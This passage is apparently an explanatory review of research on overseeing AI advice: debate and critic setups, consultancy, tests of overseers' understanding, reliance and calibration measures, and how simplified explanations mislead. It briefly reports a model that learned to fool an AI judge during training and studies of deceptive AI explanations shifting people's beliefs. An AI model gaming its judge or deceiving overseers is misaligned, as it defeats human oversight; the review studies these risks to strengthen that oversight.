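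Replacing the human judges with AI ones gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an AI judge did as well as people after a debate, and AI judges told to imitate the participants did better, at 78.5%. All these judges are older models, so an organisation that wants to use an AI judge will have to test the one it chooses.

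### Whether a correction carries over to a related question

Carro and colleagues gave another 89 people a final question about a different aspect of the same topic. For example, someone who had read the debate about US policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight that showed such aircraft to be unworkable. Of the debate experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing for a misconception, because it measures whether people use what they learned to reach a new conclusion.

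Before the debate, 50.6% of these people answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the related one correctly. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer to related subtopics, but the result does not establish this:

- The test compares the 58.4% with a coin toss, and gives p = 1.0 after correction for the many comparisons in the paper. Without that correction p would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%.
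- People answered different questions before and after, and no group answered the second question without reading a debate. The second questions may simply have been easier.
- The final score is almost the same as the 57.6% of people who answered the question they had read about. But the interval for the difference extends 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the benefit may have carried over fully or hardly at all.

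The people who had chosen the false general statement most resemble an overseer with a misconception. Across all five groups, such people got only 30% of the first specific questions right before reading or hearing any arguments. Of the 48 in this group, 23 (48%) got the related question right after the debate. The 50% expected from guessing is too high a standard for people who tend to start below it, and the results are weak evidence that the debates changed how some of them reasoned. Even so, about half gave the answer that fitted the false statement, minutes after reading a case against it.

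Many of the participants may also not have had a misconception in the first place. The researchers chose topics on which they expected people's beliefs to be weak, and the five groups' average confidence at the start was between 53 and 63 out of 100. People's general and specific answers agreed 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Someone who really believed that no aircraft can fly faster than sound would have been more consistent. For many participants, the debate probably filled a gap in their knowledge rather than corrected a misconception.

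Nobody asked the participants at the end whether supersonic aircraft exist. A judge can switch to the right statement because one debater sounded better informed, and still hold the false belief behind the earlier wrong choice. Rahman and colleagues had their judges write down their reasons, which might reveal such beliefs, but their main results are about answers and confidence. In both experiments, the final question also came in the same session as the debate, so the results can't show whether a judge would still reason correctly at an approval meeting a month later.

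### Comparing debate with an adviser that is usually right

Critics object that consultancy is too easy to beat when the adviser's side is assigned at random. An AI system in ordinary use doesn't defend the wrong answer half the time, and an overseer who accepted every answer from a good system would often outscore the judges in these debates. Assigned consultancy does show what happens when the adviser is wrong, which is when oversight matters most, but it can't establish which arrangement leads to better decisions overall because that depends on how often the adviser is wrong.

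Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose an AI adviser is right about 900 of 1,000 claims and wrong about the other 100. Suppose also that judges respond to it as they did to the consultants, and are equally accurate after a debate whichever side is right:

| Arrangement | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers caught (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
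| Accept everything | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| One adviser | 755 | 37 | 792 |
| Debate | 631 | 70 | 701 |

Debate gives the lowest overall accuracy but catches almost twice as many errors as a single adviser. With debate, people reject about four more right answers for each extra error they catch. That is worthwhile if a rejected pump rule goes to a physiologist for review, but not if rejection means throwing away good work. Debate and a single adviser lead to the same number of correct decisions when the adviser is right about 70% of the time, and above that the single adviser does better. In practice, people would probably trust a reliable adviser more than they trusted these consultants, and so catch fewer than 37 of its errors.

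Experiments with open consultancy have been less favourable to oversight methods. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and let them chat with a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, so neither group did better than the model alone. The researchers know of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. Carro and colleagues' later experiment doesn't change this, because its consultant was assigned a side.

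Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier chatbot experiment in which people seemed to answer the questions they knew and defer to the chatbot on the rest. They were most accurate on the factual questions for which they hadn't consulted the chatbot. Any test of debate should therefore record what judges know beforehand, as Rahman and Carro did, and compare the results with those from simply accepting the AI's answer.

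In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. Both groups were right about 74% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4's 75%. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Some said they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right.

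This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The list did not counteract it, perhaps because, in experts' judgement, only 39% of its points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A board member who has already read that the controller is safe would probably research it the same way. It may therefore help to withhold the AI's recommendation until overseers have read both sides and written down an answer, although these experiments did not test that.

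### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues did find that debate had an advantage over open consultancy, though with AI judges. They asked whether debate gives better reward labels, which are the verdicts on a model's answers that developers use to train it. In their format, one model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. They tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming problems and logic puzzles.

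Adding the critic improved the judge's score in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues trace this to two conditions, both of which held in the first three pairs and failed in the other two:

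1. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The judge checked what the critic said and did not merely summarise it. In one of the pairs that failed, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and nobody has tried this test on human judges. But both conditions are worth checking before relying on a critic. Specialists could prepare a few dozen explanations, some with a known flaw, and count the flaws the critic finds that overseers miss. They could then observe whether overseers investigate the critic's objections or accept whichever adviser sounds more confident.

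The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument hardly changed a verdict. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not have the same effect, because it added more advocacy and no independent check. For many approvals, one critique of the AI's explanation could therefore give most of the benefit of a full debate with much less reading.

The same logic applies when developers train an adviser, because a model that learns to convince a weak judge also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, a model trained without an opponent soon fooled an AI judge, but the judge stayed accurate when a critic took part. The paper warns that critics can also learn to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them.

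### Setting up a second opinion

The experiments support a modest arrangement for decisions in which a missed error would be costly:

1. Take the critic from a different developer if possible. This may reduce the risk that it shares the first model's picture of the subject, although none of these experiments tested it.
2. Give both advisers the sources and make them quote the relevant passages, since debate has helped most when it brought evidence to the judge.
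3. Tell the critic to say where the simplification stops being true and which decision that affects. Otherwise it may win on some other point and leave the misconception in place.
4. Have the overseer write down an answer after reading both sides, before learning which one the AI recommends.
5. If the two advisers disagree about a fact that the overseer can't check, send the question to a specialist.

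When a decision is routine and the adviser is reliable, reading a second adviser's objections may not be worth the time, and the objections will also lead overseers to reject some good answers.

When the argument is long, it is safer to rely on checks that work however persuasive the advisers are. Zhang and colleagues analyse an arrangement in which the overseer has one adviser and accepts a claim only after enough small checks have passed. For example, an organiser can test the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by comparing randomly chosen requirements with the records. If one of 20 requirements fails, checking ten of them finds it half the time, whatever the AI says. This works only when somebody can work out how likely each check is to catch an error, and Zhang and colleagues have so far simulated the arrangement only with AI systems as both adviser and overseer. For the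 pump, one such check would be to run the controller on a circuit of elastic tubes and see whether the pressure overshoots.

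## Testing what overseers have understood

A second adviser can persuade an overseer to drop a wrong answer without changing how the overseer understands the subject. Whoever sets up the oversight therefore needs to find out what overseers believe after reading an explanation. People are poor judges of their own understanding, so asking overseers whether they understood the explanation is the easiest method but an unreliable one.

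### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
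3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step led to the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A board member will probably notice that they have forgotten the pump's target pressure, but may not notice that they can't explain why the pressure rises late.

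One reason may be that "how does this work?" can mean either how to operate a device or how its parts produce its behaviour. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people can confuse these two kinds of knowledge. A board member who can set the controller's target and silence its alarm might honestly say that they understand how it works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI system, which overseers usually have at hand.

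People can know much less than they say they do. In an international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, more than 70% of people said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% could pick out the accepted definition and explanation from three options for each.

### The same illusion with explanations of an AI system

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted this procedure to an AI model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They explored the table for up to ten minutes, wrote down how they thought the model worked, predicted its output in new cases and then saw how many predictions they had got right. Forty people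 did this with a researcher present. Another 107, recruited online, did it alone and also rated their understanding before they saw any explanations.

| When people rated their understanding (1–7) | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
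| After predicting its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People working alone got an average of 2.66 of the eight predictions right, when guessing would have given 1.86. Yet their ratings hardly changed until they saw their results. Writing an explanation made people noticeably less sure only when a researcher was present, perhaps because those people put in more effort. People with a researcher present explored the table for an average of 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for those working alone.

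Some participants also formed rules from a few cases. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that other facts, such as gender, also affected those predictions. An overseer who did this would have a misconception about the system that a rating of 5 out of 7 would not reveal.

A fall in someone's rating of their own understanding doesn't reveal a misconception either. In three experiments, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that trying to explain one thing makes people feel they know less about others. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper said they knew less about how snow forms. A board member who becomes less sure after explaining the controller may be more willing to call a physiologist, but finding out which of their beliefs is wrong takes questions with right and wrong answers.

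### Explanations that people liked but learned less from

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared ratings of summaries with answers to comprehension questions. They chose 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people, and GPT-4 wrote six more for each. The 150 participants, none with medical training, each read some of these summaries without knowing who had written them, and answered three multiple-choice questions per summary about the study's motivation, methods and results.

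People rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as human-written ones for simplicity, coherence and accuracy, but they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. When they wrote down what they remembered with the summary out of view, there was no significant difference.

Better ratings were only weakly associated with better scores. Standard readability formulas, which use measures such as word and sentence length, were misleading because they scored GPT-4's summaries as easier than the human ones. People's opinions of their own expertise were no better a guide. Those who called themselves experts on a topic got all three questions wrong about half the time, compared with 13% for those who had never come across it. The self-described experts also tended to spend less time on the task, so some may have been careless. Many participants probably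 were, since only a third of the responses passed the researchers' stricter checks on attention and speed.

Analogies can have a similar effect. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, 44 high school students in China answered 20 multiple-choice questions about four concepts they hadn't yet studied. All had textbook explanations, and half also had analogies written by GPT-4o. The analogies raised students' confidence in both biology and physics, but significantly improved their accuracy only in biology. Within each group and concept, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.2 or less).

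Students' answers to one biology question show how a sound analogy can still mislead. In the immune system, some cells recognise an invader and others, called plasma cells, release antibodies against it. The textbook covered both jobs, but the analogy covered only the second. Among the 22 students given the analogy, six fewer answered correctly than in the group without it, and some seem to have believed that plasma cells do the recognising. That difference could be chance, but two students given the analogy said in interviews that they read it first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. An overseer who has both a simplification and its source may do the same.

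### Simplifications that helped

The largest experiment is more encouraging. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues tested 4,563 people on 31 short texts from fields such as medicine, law and finance. They used Google's Gemini models to simplify each text while losing as little content as possible, after refining the instructions over 824 rounds with automatic checks for missing or distorted claims. Participants saw the original, the simplified version or both.

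People who read the simplified version answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the original. The gain was much larger for medical research articles, at 14.6 points. On one of these articles, 38% more of the readers could say what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring and emphysema. The original said that gas exchange "is impaired", in a sentence full of technical terms, while the simplified version said plainly that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly.

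Readers' confidence rose too, in more of the fields than accuracy did. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that measuring confidence is not a good substitute for measuring comprehension. People did worse on some questions after reading the simplified text, and the researchers can't tell whether this was due to chance or a distortion.

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared GPT-4's summaries of research papers with the researchers' own lay summaries, written for the journal *PNAS*. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists*, 250 people read summaries from 20 of these pairs, answered a multiple-choice question about each and described the findings in their own words. After reading GPT-4's version, they chose the right answer more often and gave more detailed and accurate descriptions.

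*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, May 2026) tested summaries tailored to each reader. Fifty people without medical training first read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote each person a summary based on those questions. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83, with 27 people doing better and 13 doing worse. They also rated the tailored summaries higher, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had understood.

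The design does not rule out other explanations. The expert summaries always came first, so practice may have helped, and asking questions might have improved comprehension even without a tailored summary. The results also cover only the 50 people who finished, out of 83 who started.

Chan and colleagues also measured the risks of tailoring in a separate set of summaries by five models. When GPT-5.2 received a profile of the reader, the share of its added explanations that an automatic checker could confirm fell from 64% to 51%. The checker looked at only five excerpts from the medical literature for each claim, so an unconfirmed explanation wasn't necessarily false. Biased statements about social groups were rarer. Neither GPT model produced any, but they appeared in 6.5% of the summaries by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it received the profile as a first-person life story.

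### Why the results differ

| Study | AI explanation | Compared with | Comprehension with the AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 summary | Summary that people wrote for lay readers | Worse |
| *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* | Textbook plus GPT-4o analogy | Textbook alone | Better in biology, no clear change in physics |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Text simplified by Gemini | Original text | Better |
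| Markowitz | GPT-4 summary | Authors' own lay summary | Better |
| Chan and colleagues | Chatbot and tailored GPT-5.2 summary | Expert-written lay summary | Better |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the AI simplifications were compared with. Guidroz and colleagues compared simplified texts with difficult originals. The human-written lay summaries in *PNAS* scored 13.0 on a 100-point readability scale where higher is easier, barely above the 12.5 for the abstracts, while GPT-4's summaries scored 17.6. The human summaries that Guo and colleagues used were shorter than GPT-4's, so readers may have found the answers in them more easily. An AI simplification is therefore likely to help an overseer who would otherwise read the specialist document, but it may be worse than a summary by someone who writes well for non-experts.

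The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did worse than people in one study and better in another. A newer model may have helped in the experiment by Chan and colleagues, but other features of the experiment make this hard to judge.

Being able to look back at the text doesn't seem to explain the difference either. In the study by Guo and colleagues, people could see the summary while answering the multiple-choice questions and still did worse with GPT-4's. Guidroz and colleagues tested people both with and without the text in view. Scores were up to nine points lower without it, but people who read the simplified version still scored about four points higher than those who read the original.

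The kind of question matters more for oversight. Most of these questions were about what the text stated, and Chan and colleagues deliberately chose questions that readers could answer from the summary alone. A board member could get full marks on such a test by repeating that a blockage raises the pressure behind it, and still approve the faulty pump rule. The studies give good evidence that simplification can help people take in what a text says, but little evidence about what people will wrongly infer from it.

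### A test for overseers

A test that looks for misconceptions needs different questions and a measurement before the explanation as well as after it:

1. Give a pre-test before overseers read the explanation. Include "I don't know" as an answer, so that they don't have to guess. Without a pre-test, nobody can tell whether the explanation caused a wrong belief or the overseer already had it.
2. Let them read the explanation in the form, and for about as long, as they would at work.
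3. Test them immediately. Leave the explanation in view only if they will have it when they make real decisions.
4. Include some questions about what the explanation states, to check that they took it in, and some transfer questions, which ask about a case it didn't cover and need the underlying idea.
5. For each misconception that an audit of the explanation predicts, write transfer questions whose most tempting wrong answer is the one that the misconception implies.
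6. After each answer, ask for a reason and for how sure they are.

The pre-test and the immediate test should use different but equally hard questions. With enough overseers, half can take one version first and half the other. A comparison group should read a different explanation or the original document, because people may improve just from taking a test twice. A later retest can show whether a misconception lasts.

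For the pump controller, one transfer question might be:

*A patient's blood pressure is steady but below its target. The controller raises the pump's speed once and then holds it there. Nothing is blocked, and the patient's body makes no other adjustment. Half a second later, the pressure has risen slightly but is still below the target. What will it do over the next few seconds?*

- *A. Keep rising*
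- *B. Stay about where it is*
- *C. Fall back to where it started*
- *D. I don't know*

The right answer is A, because the vessels are still stretching. The pipe analogy suggests B. Choosing C points to some other wrong belief, perhaps that the pump gives the blood a single push, and choosing D points to a gap in knowledge. The question leaves out the words "stretch" and "elastic" because they could remind a board member of something they wouldn't think of when reading the rule.

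The reason an overseer gives matters as much as the answer they choose. Someone might choose A, the right answer, because they wrongly believe the pump's motor is slow to speed up. Someone who chooses B, writes that pressure settles as soon as the flow changes, and is sure of it almost certainly has the misconception.

Counting only the right answers could hide the harm. Suppose 40 board members from several hospitals answer questions like this one before and after reading the pipe explanation (the numbers are invented):

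| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 8 | 14 |
| B (rigid pipes) | 6 | 20 |
| C (other wrong belief) | 4 | 2 |
| D (don't know) | 22 | 4 |

The share of right answers rises from 20% to 35%, so the explanation would look like a success on an ordinary comprehension test. But the number of people reasoning from rigid pipes has more than tripled, and most of those who had been aware that they didn't know the answer now think they know it. The number who might call a physiologist has fallen from 22 of the 40 to perhaps four.

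One question is too few to test a single overseer, because someone guessing among A, B and C will pick B, the pipe answer, a third of the time. With three questions about the same misconception, a guesser would give the pipe answer to all three only about 4% of the time (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓). The other two could cover how the pressure changes after the pump slows down, and how long a nurse should wait before judging whether a change of speed has worked.

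An AI system can draft the questions. Guo and colleagues used a different model from the one that wrote the summaries, so that the questions wouldn't favour the summarising model's text, and people reviewed every question. For the *RELAY* study, GPT-4o drafted ten questions per review and medical annotators chose four. A specialist should also check the answers for an oversight test, because a model that treats vessels as rigid pipes might mark B as correct.

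Written reasons take longer to assess than multiple-choice answers, and they are useful only if people make an effort. In pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found that many online participants wrote too little for anyone to judge what they had understood. Overseers may do better if someone talks through their answers with them. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of participants who worked with a researcher, and 69% of those who worked alone, agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding.

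## Measuring whether overseers accept right outputs and reject wrong ones

A comprehension test measures what overseers believe, but not which outputs they approve. A board member who thinks of vessels as rigid pipes might still reject the faulty pump rule because it looks reckless, and one who answered every question correctly might approve it when busy. Anyone who sets up oversight therefore has to measure decisions as well. The usual method is to give people a mix of right and wrong outputs, without telling them which is which, and record which ones they accept.

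### Two rates instead of one

Reliance means acting on the AI's output. It is appropriate when the output is right. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure the two separately:

- Agreement is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept.
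- Recovery is the share of its wrong answers that people reject in favour of the right one.

An overseer who only approves or rejects doesn't have to supply the right answer, so in that case recovery is simply the share of wrong outputs they catch. If the AI is right with probability p, the two rates determine overall accuracy:

accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

When the AI is usually right, accuracy depends almost entirely on agreement. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, people solved visual puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read a written explanation agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each option agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. The second row below shows what the same people would score with a better AI if their two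 rates stayed the same:

| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Accuracy with written explanation | Accuracy with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 80.8% | 73.9% |

With the better AI, the written explanation looks superior by seven points, although people who read it recover from fewer than half as many errors. (The differences between these two groups could be chance, and their answers came from different AI models, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair of rates.)

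Overseers can also easily raise one rate by lowering the other. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe an earlier experiment that made people think harder, for example by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. To tell better judgement from suspicion, an organisation can subtract the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept from the share of right ones they accept. Someone who approves 90% of outputs without reading them scores zero, because they accept right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

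### Calibration of confidence

Overseers also need to judge their own decisions well enough to know when to ask for help. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. An overseer who is 80% sure of each of 100 decisions and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated. But because their confidence never varies, they can't use it to choose which decisions to send to a specialist. A second overseer might be 90% sure of 50 decisions and get 45 right, and 70% sure of the other 50 and get 35 right. This person is equally accurate and well calibrated, and can send the less certain half to a specialist. A good measurement therefore reports both calibration and how much confidence differs between right and wrong decisions.

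### An analogy that helps with some faults and hides others

A single catch rate can also mislead, because an explanation may help with one kind of fault and do harm with another. Suppose the hospital's AI has written 100 faulty pump rules. Of these, 60 look wrong to someone who pictures rigid pipes, such as a rule that keeps the pump at full speed against a blocked outlet. The other 40 look fine in that picture, such as the rule that ignores stretching. Suppose also that a board member catches these shares of them (all the numbers are invented):

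| Kind of fault | Number | Caught without an explanation | Caught with the pipe analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks wrong in the pipe picture | 60 | 18 (30%) | 42 (70%) |
| Looks fine in the pipe picture | 40 | 12 (30%) | 2 (5%) |
| All faults | 100 | 30 | 44 |

The analogy clearly improves the total, but it reduces the number of hidden faults caught from 12 to 2 out of 40. A board member with no explanation might have caught those 12 by asking a physiologist about rules that made no sense to them. The analogy makes the rules seem to make sense, so the board member has no reason to ask.

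Whether the analogy does more good than harm depends on what share of the faults is hidden. If that share is h, the board member catches 0.70 × (1 − h) + 0.05 × h of all faults with the analogy and 0.30 without it. The two are equal when h = 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or about 62%, and above that the analogy does net harm. It can also do net harm at a lower share if hidden faults are more dangerous than visible ones. In the table, the board member catches 24 more visible faults and 10 fewer hidden ones with the analogy, so it does net harm if a hidden fault causes more than 2.4 times as much damage as a visible one.

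The analogy can also lead people to reject good rules. A rule that waits ten seconds between changes of speed seems sluggish to someone who expects the pressure to respond at once. In an exploratory analysis of an experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a student's first answer. Students who were least sure of that answer switched to the AI's in 82% of cases, and those who were surest switched in 36%. Confidence thus makes people less likely to take advice, whether good or bad, and a misconception can make them more confident.

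None of the experiments below sorted the AI's errors by whether the explanation would make them look right. Their recovery rates therefore combine all errors, like the 44 in the table, and could rise even if recovery fell for the errors that the explanation makes look right.

### When explanations improved both rates

The most encouraging result comes from Cohen and colleagues' experiment with logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Eighty university students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers had chosen questions on which it gave six right answers and four wrong ones. All the students saw its answer, and three of the four groups saw something more:

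| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations answered more accurately both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and were the only group more accurate than the AI alone. So the explanations did not just make them more trusting. One possible reason is that an argument for a wrong answer to a logic question must contain a bad step, and readers can check each step against the question.

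Even so, these students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The study also used just four wrong answers, each judged by 20 students per group, and a different four might have produced a different result. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, probably by mistake, so the strength of the evidence on recovery is unclear.

The same team's experiments with visual puzzles, in which people work out which panel completes a grid of shapes, gave a different result. Among 100 students, any kind of AI help raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but nothing the researchers added to the bare answer made a significant difference. In the smaller experiment, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the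 answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't improve their accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a spatial one. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different AI models, so they can't show that the type of problem made the difference. An overseer of a pump controller has to picture a process that changes over time, which may be more like the puzzles than the LSAT.

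### When explanations only made people more trusting

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran a larger experiment with 320 people. Each participant made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. A quarter of them saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the others also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

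Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but reliance did. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. The persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive one had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Explanations did not clearly change how closely people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

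Greater reliance can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to accept its outputs, whether right or wrong. Accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which could be hard to detect in an experiment. But the share of the AI's errors that people catch falls by five points, which matters much more to an organisation that employs overseers to catch them.

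Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how adding an explanation to an AI system's wrong verdict affects people's beliefs. Their 589 participants rated how true 20 statements were on a five-point scale, saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. The researchers deliberately made some verdicts wrong. Some participants saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also read a reason written by GPT-3, a much older model than today's.

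A wrong label by itself lowered belief in true news headlines by 1.72 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Adding an explanation increased these effects by another 0.72 and 0.32 points, respectively. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this may be partly because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to adjust their ratings when the verdict is right.

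For false headlines, explanations were less convincing when their reasons didn't logically support the verdict. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could help. But this training would not help with the faulty pump rule, which follows logically from the pipe comparison. The board member would need to know a fact about blood vessels to see the problem.

### Length and wording

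The length of an explanation is easy to control, so it would be useful to know which length works best. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers by GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted an error in seven of them by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. They then divided the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length:

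| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

With only seven wrong answers across three lengths, or just over two per length on average, the medium length's better result may only mean that its errors were easier to see. The low catch rates are more informative, because each wrong conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it and readers needed no outside knowledge to notice. Some did notice, and one wrote that there was "a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues suggest showing the reasoning and the conclusion separately, so that a mismatch stands out.

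Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, also varied length, but they measured confidence. In their main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations by three older models and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model itself gave to its answer, which people don't normally see. They define two differences:

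- The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence in them.
- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's own probability, both gaps narrowed.

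An organisation can ask for wording that reflects the model's confidence, but that wording is only as reliable as the model's probabilities. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so wording that faithfully expressed those probabilities would have made matters worse. Tests of the system on questions with known answers should therefore also check its stated confidence.

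### The easiness effect

A simplification can affect an overseer's decisions even when it contains no mistake, because people who find a text easy may conclude that the subject is easy. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, had laypeople read scientific arguments that were either easy or hard to understand. In two experiments, people found the easy arguments more persuasive. They were also surer of their own evaluation after reading an easy argument, and less inclined to ask an expert for help with a decision.

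Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* describes a follow-up by some of the same researchers, which found the effect with real articles too. People trusted their own judgement more and had less desire to consult someone more knowledgeable when they had read articles written for the public rather than for experts. The researchers suggest that a simplified account may make readers feel they already have a fairly complete picture. The 73 participants were Germans with a range of educational backgrounds, according to Fradera, a writer for the British Psychological Society.

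This is one way an explanation could reduce the number of hidden faults the board member catches from 12 to 2. But these studies measured how people felt about deciding alone, not whether they decided badly. Someone who has learned enough from an explanation needs an expert less often, and referring fewer cases does harm only when the person gets those cases wrong. The participants also did not oversee AI systems or answer for the consequences, as a hospital board does.

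A scientific style also wins readers' trust. In an online study of 1,467 lay readers, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues varied how easy summaries were to read and how scientific they sounded (*Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*). Scientific style affected trust more than ease of reading did. Making an AI's explanations harder to read would therefore be a poor remedy, particularly if they still sounded scientific.

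Simple summaries can also change what people read. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with about 200 people each, using summaries of research papers at three levels of complexity. Readers had to click a heading to open each part of a summary. The simplest versions generally gave the best reading experience to people who knew little about the topic. People who knew more about it were more likely to skip parts of the simple versions, most often the part on the study's limitations. This happened even in the third experiment, where the simple versions explained details instead of leaving them out.

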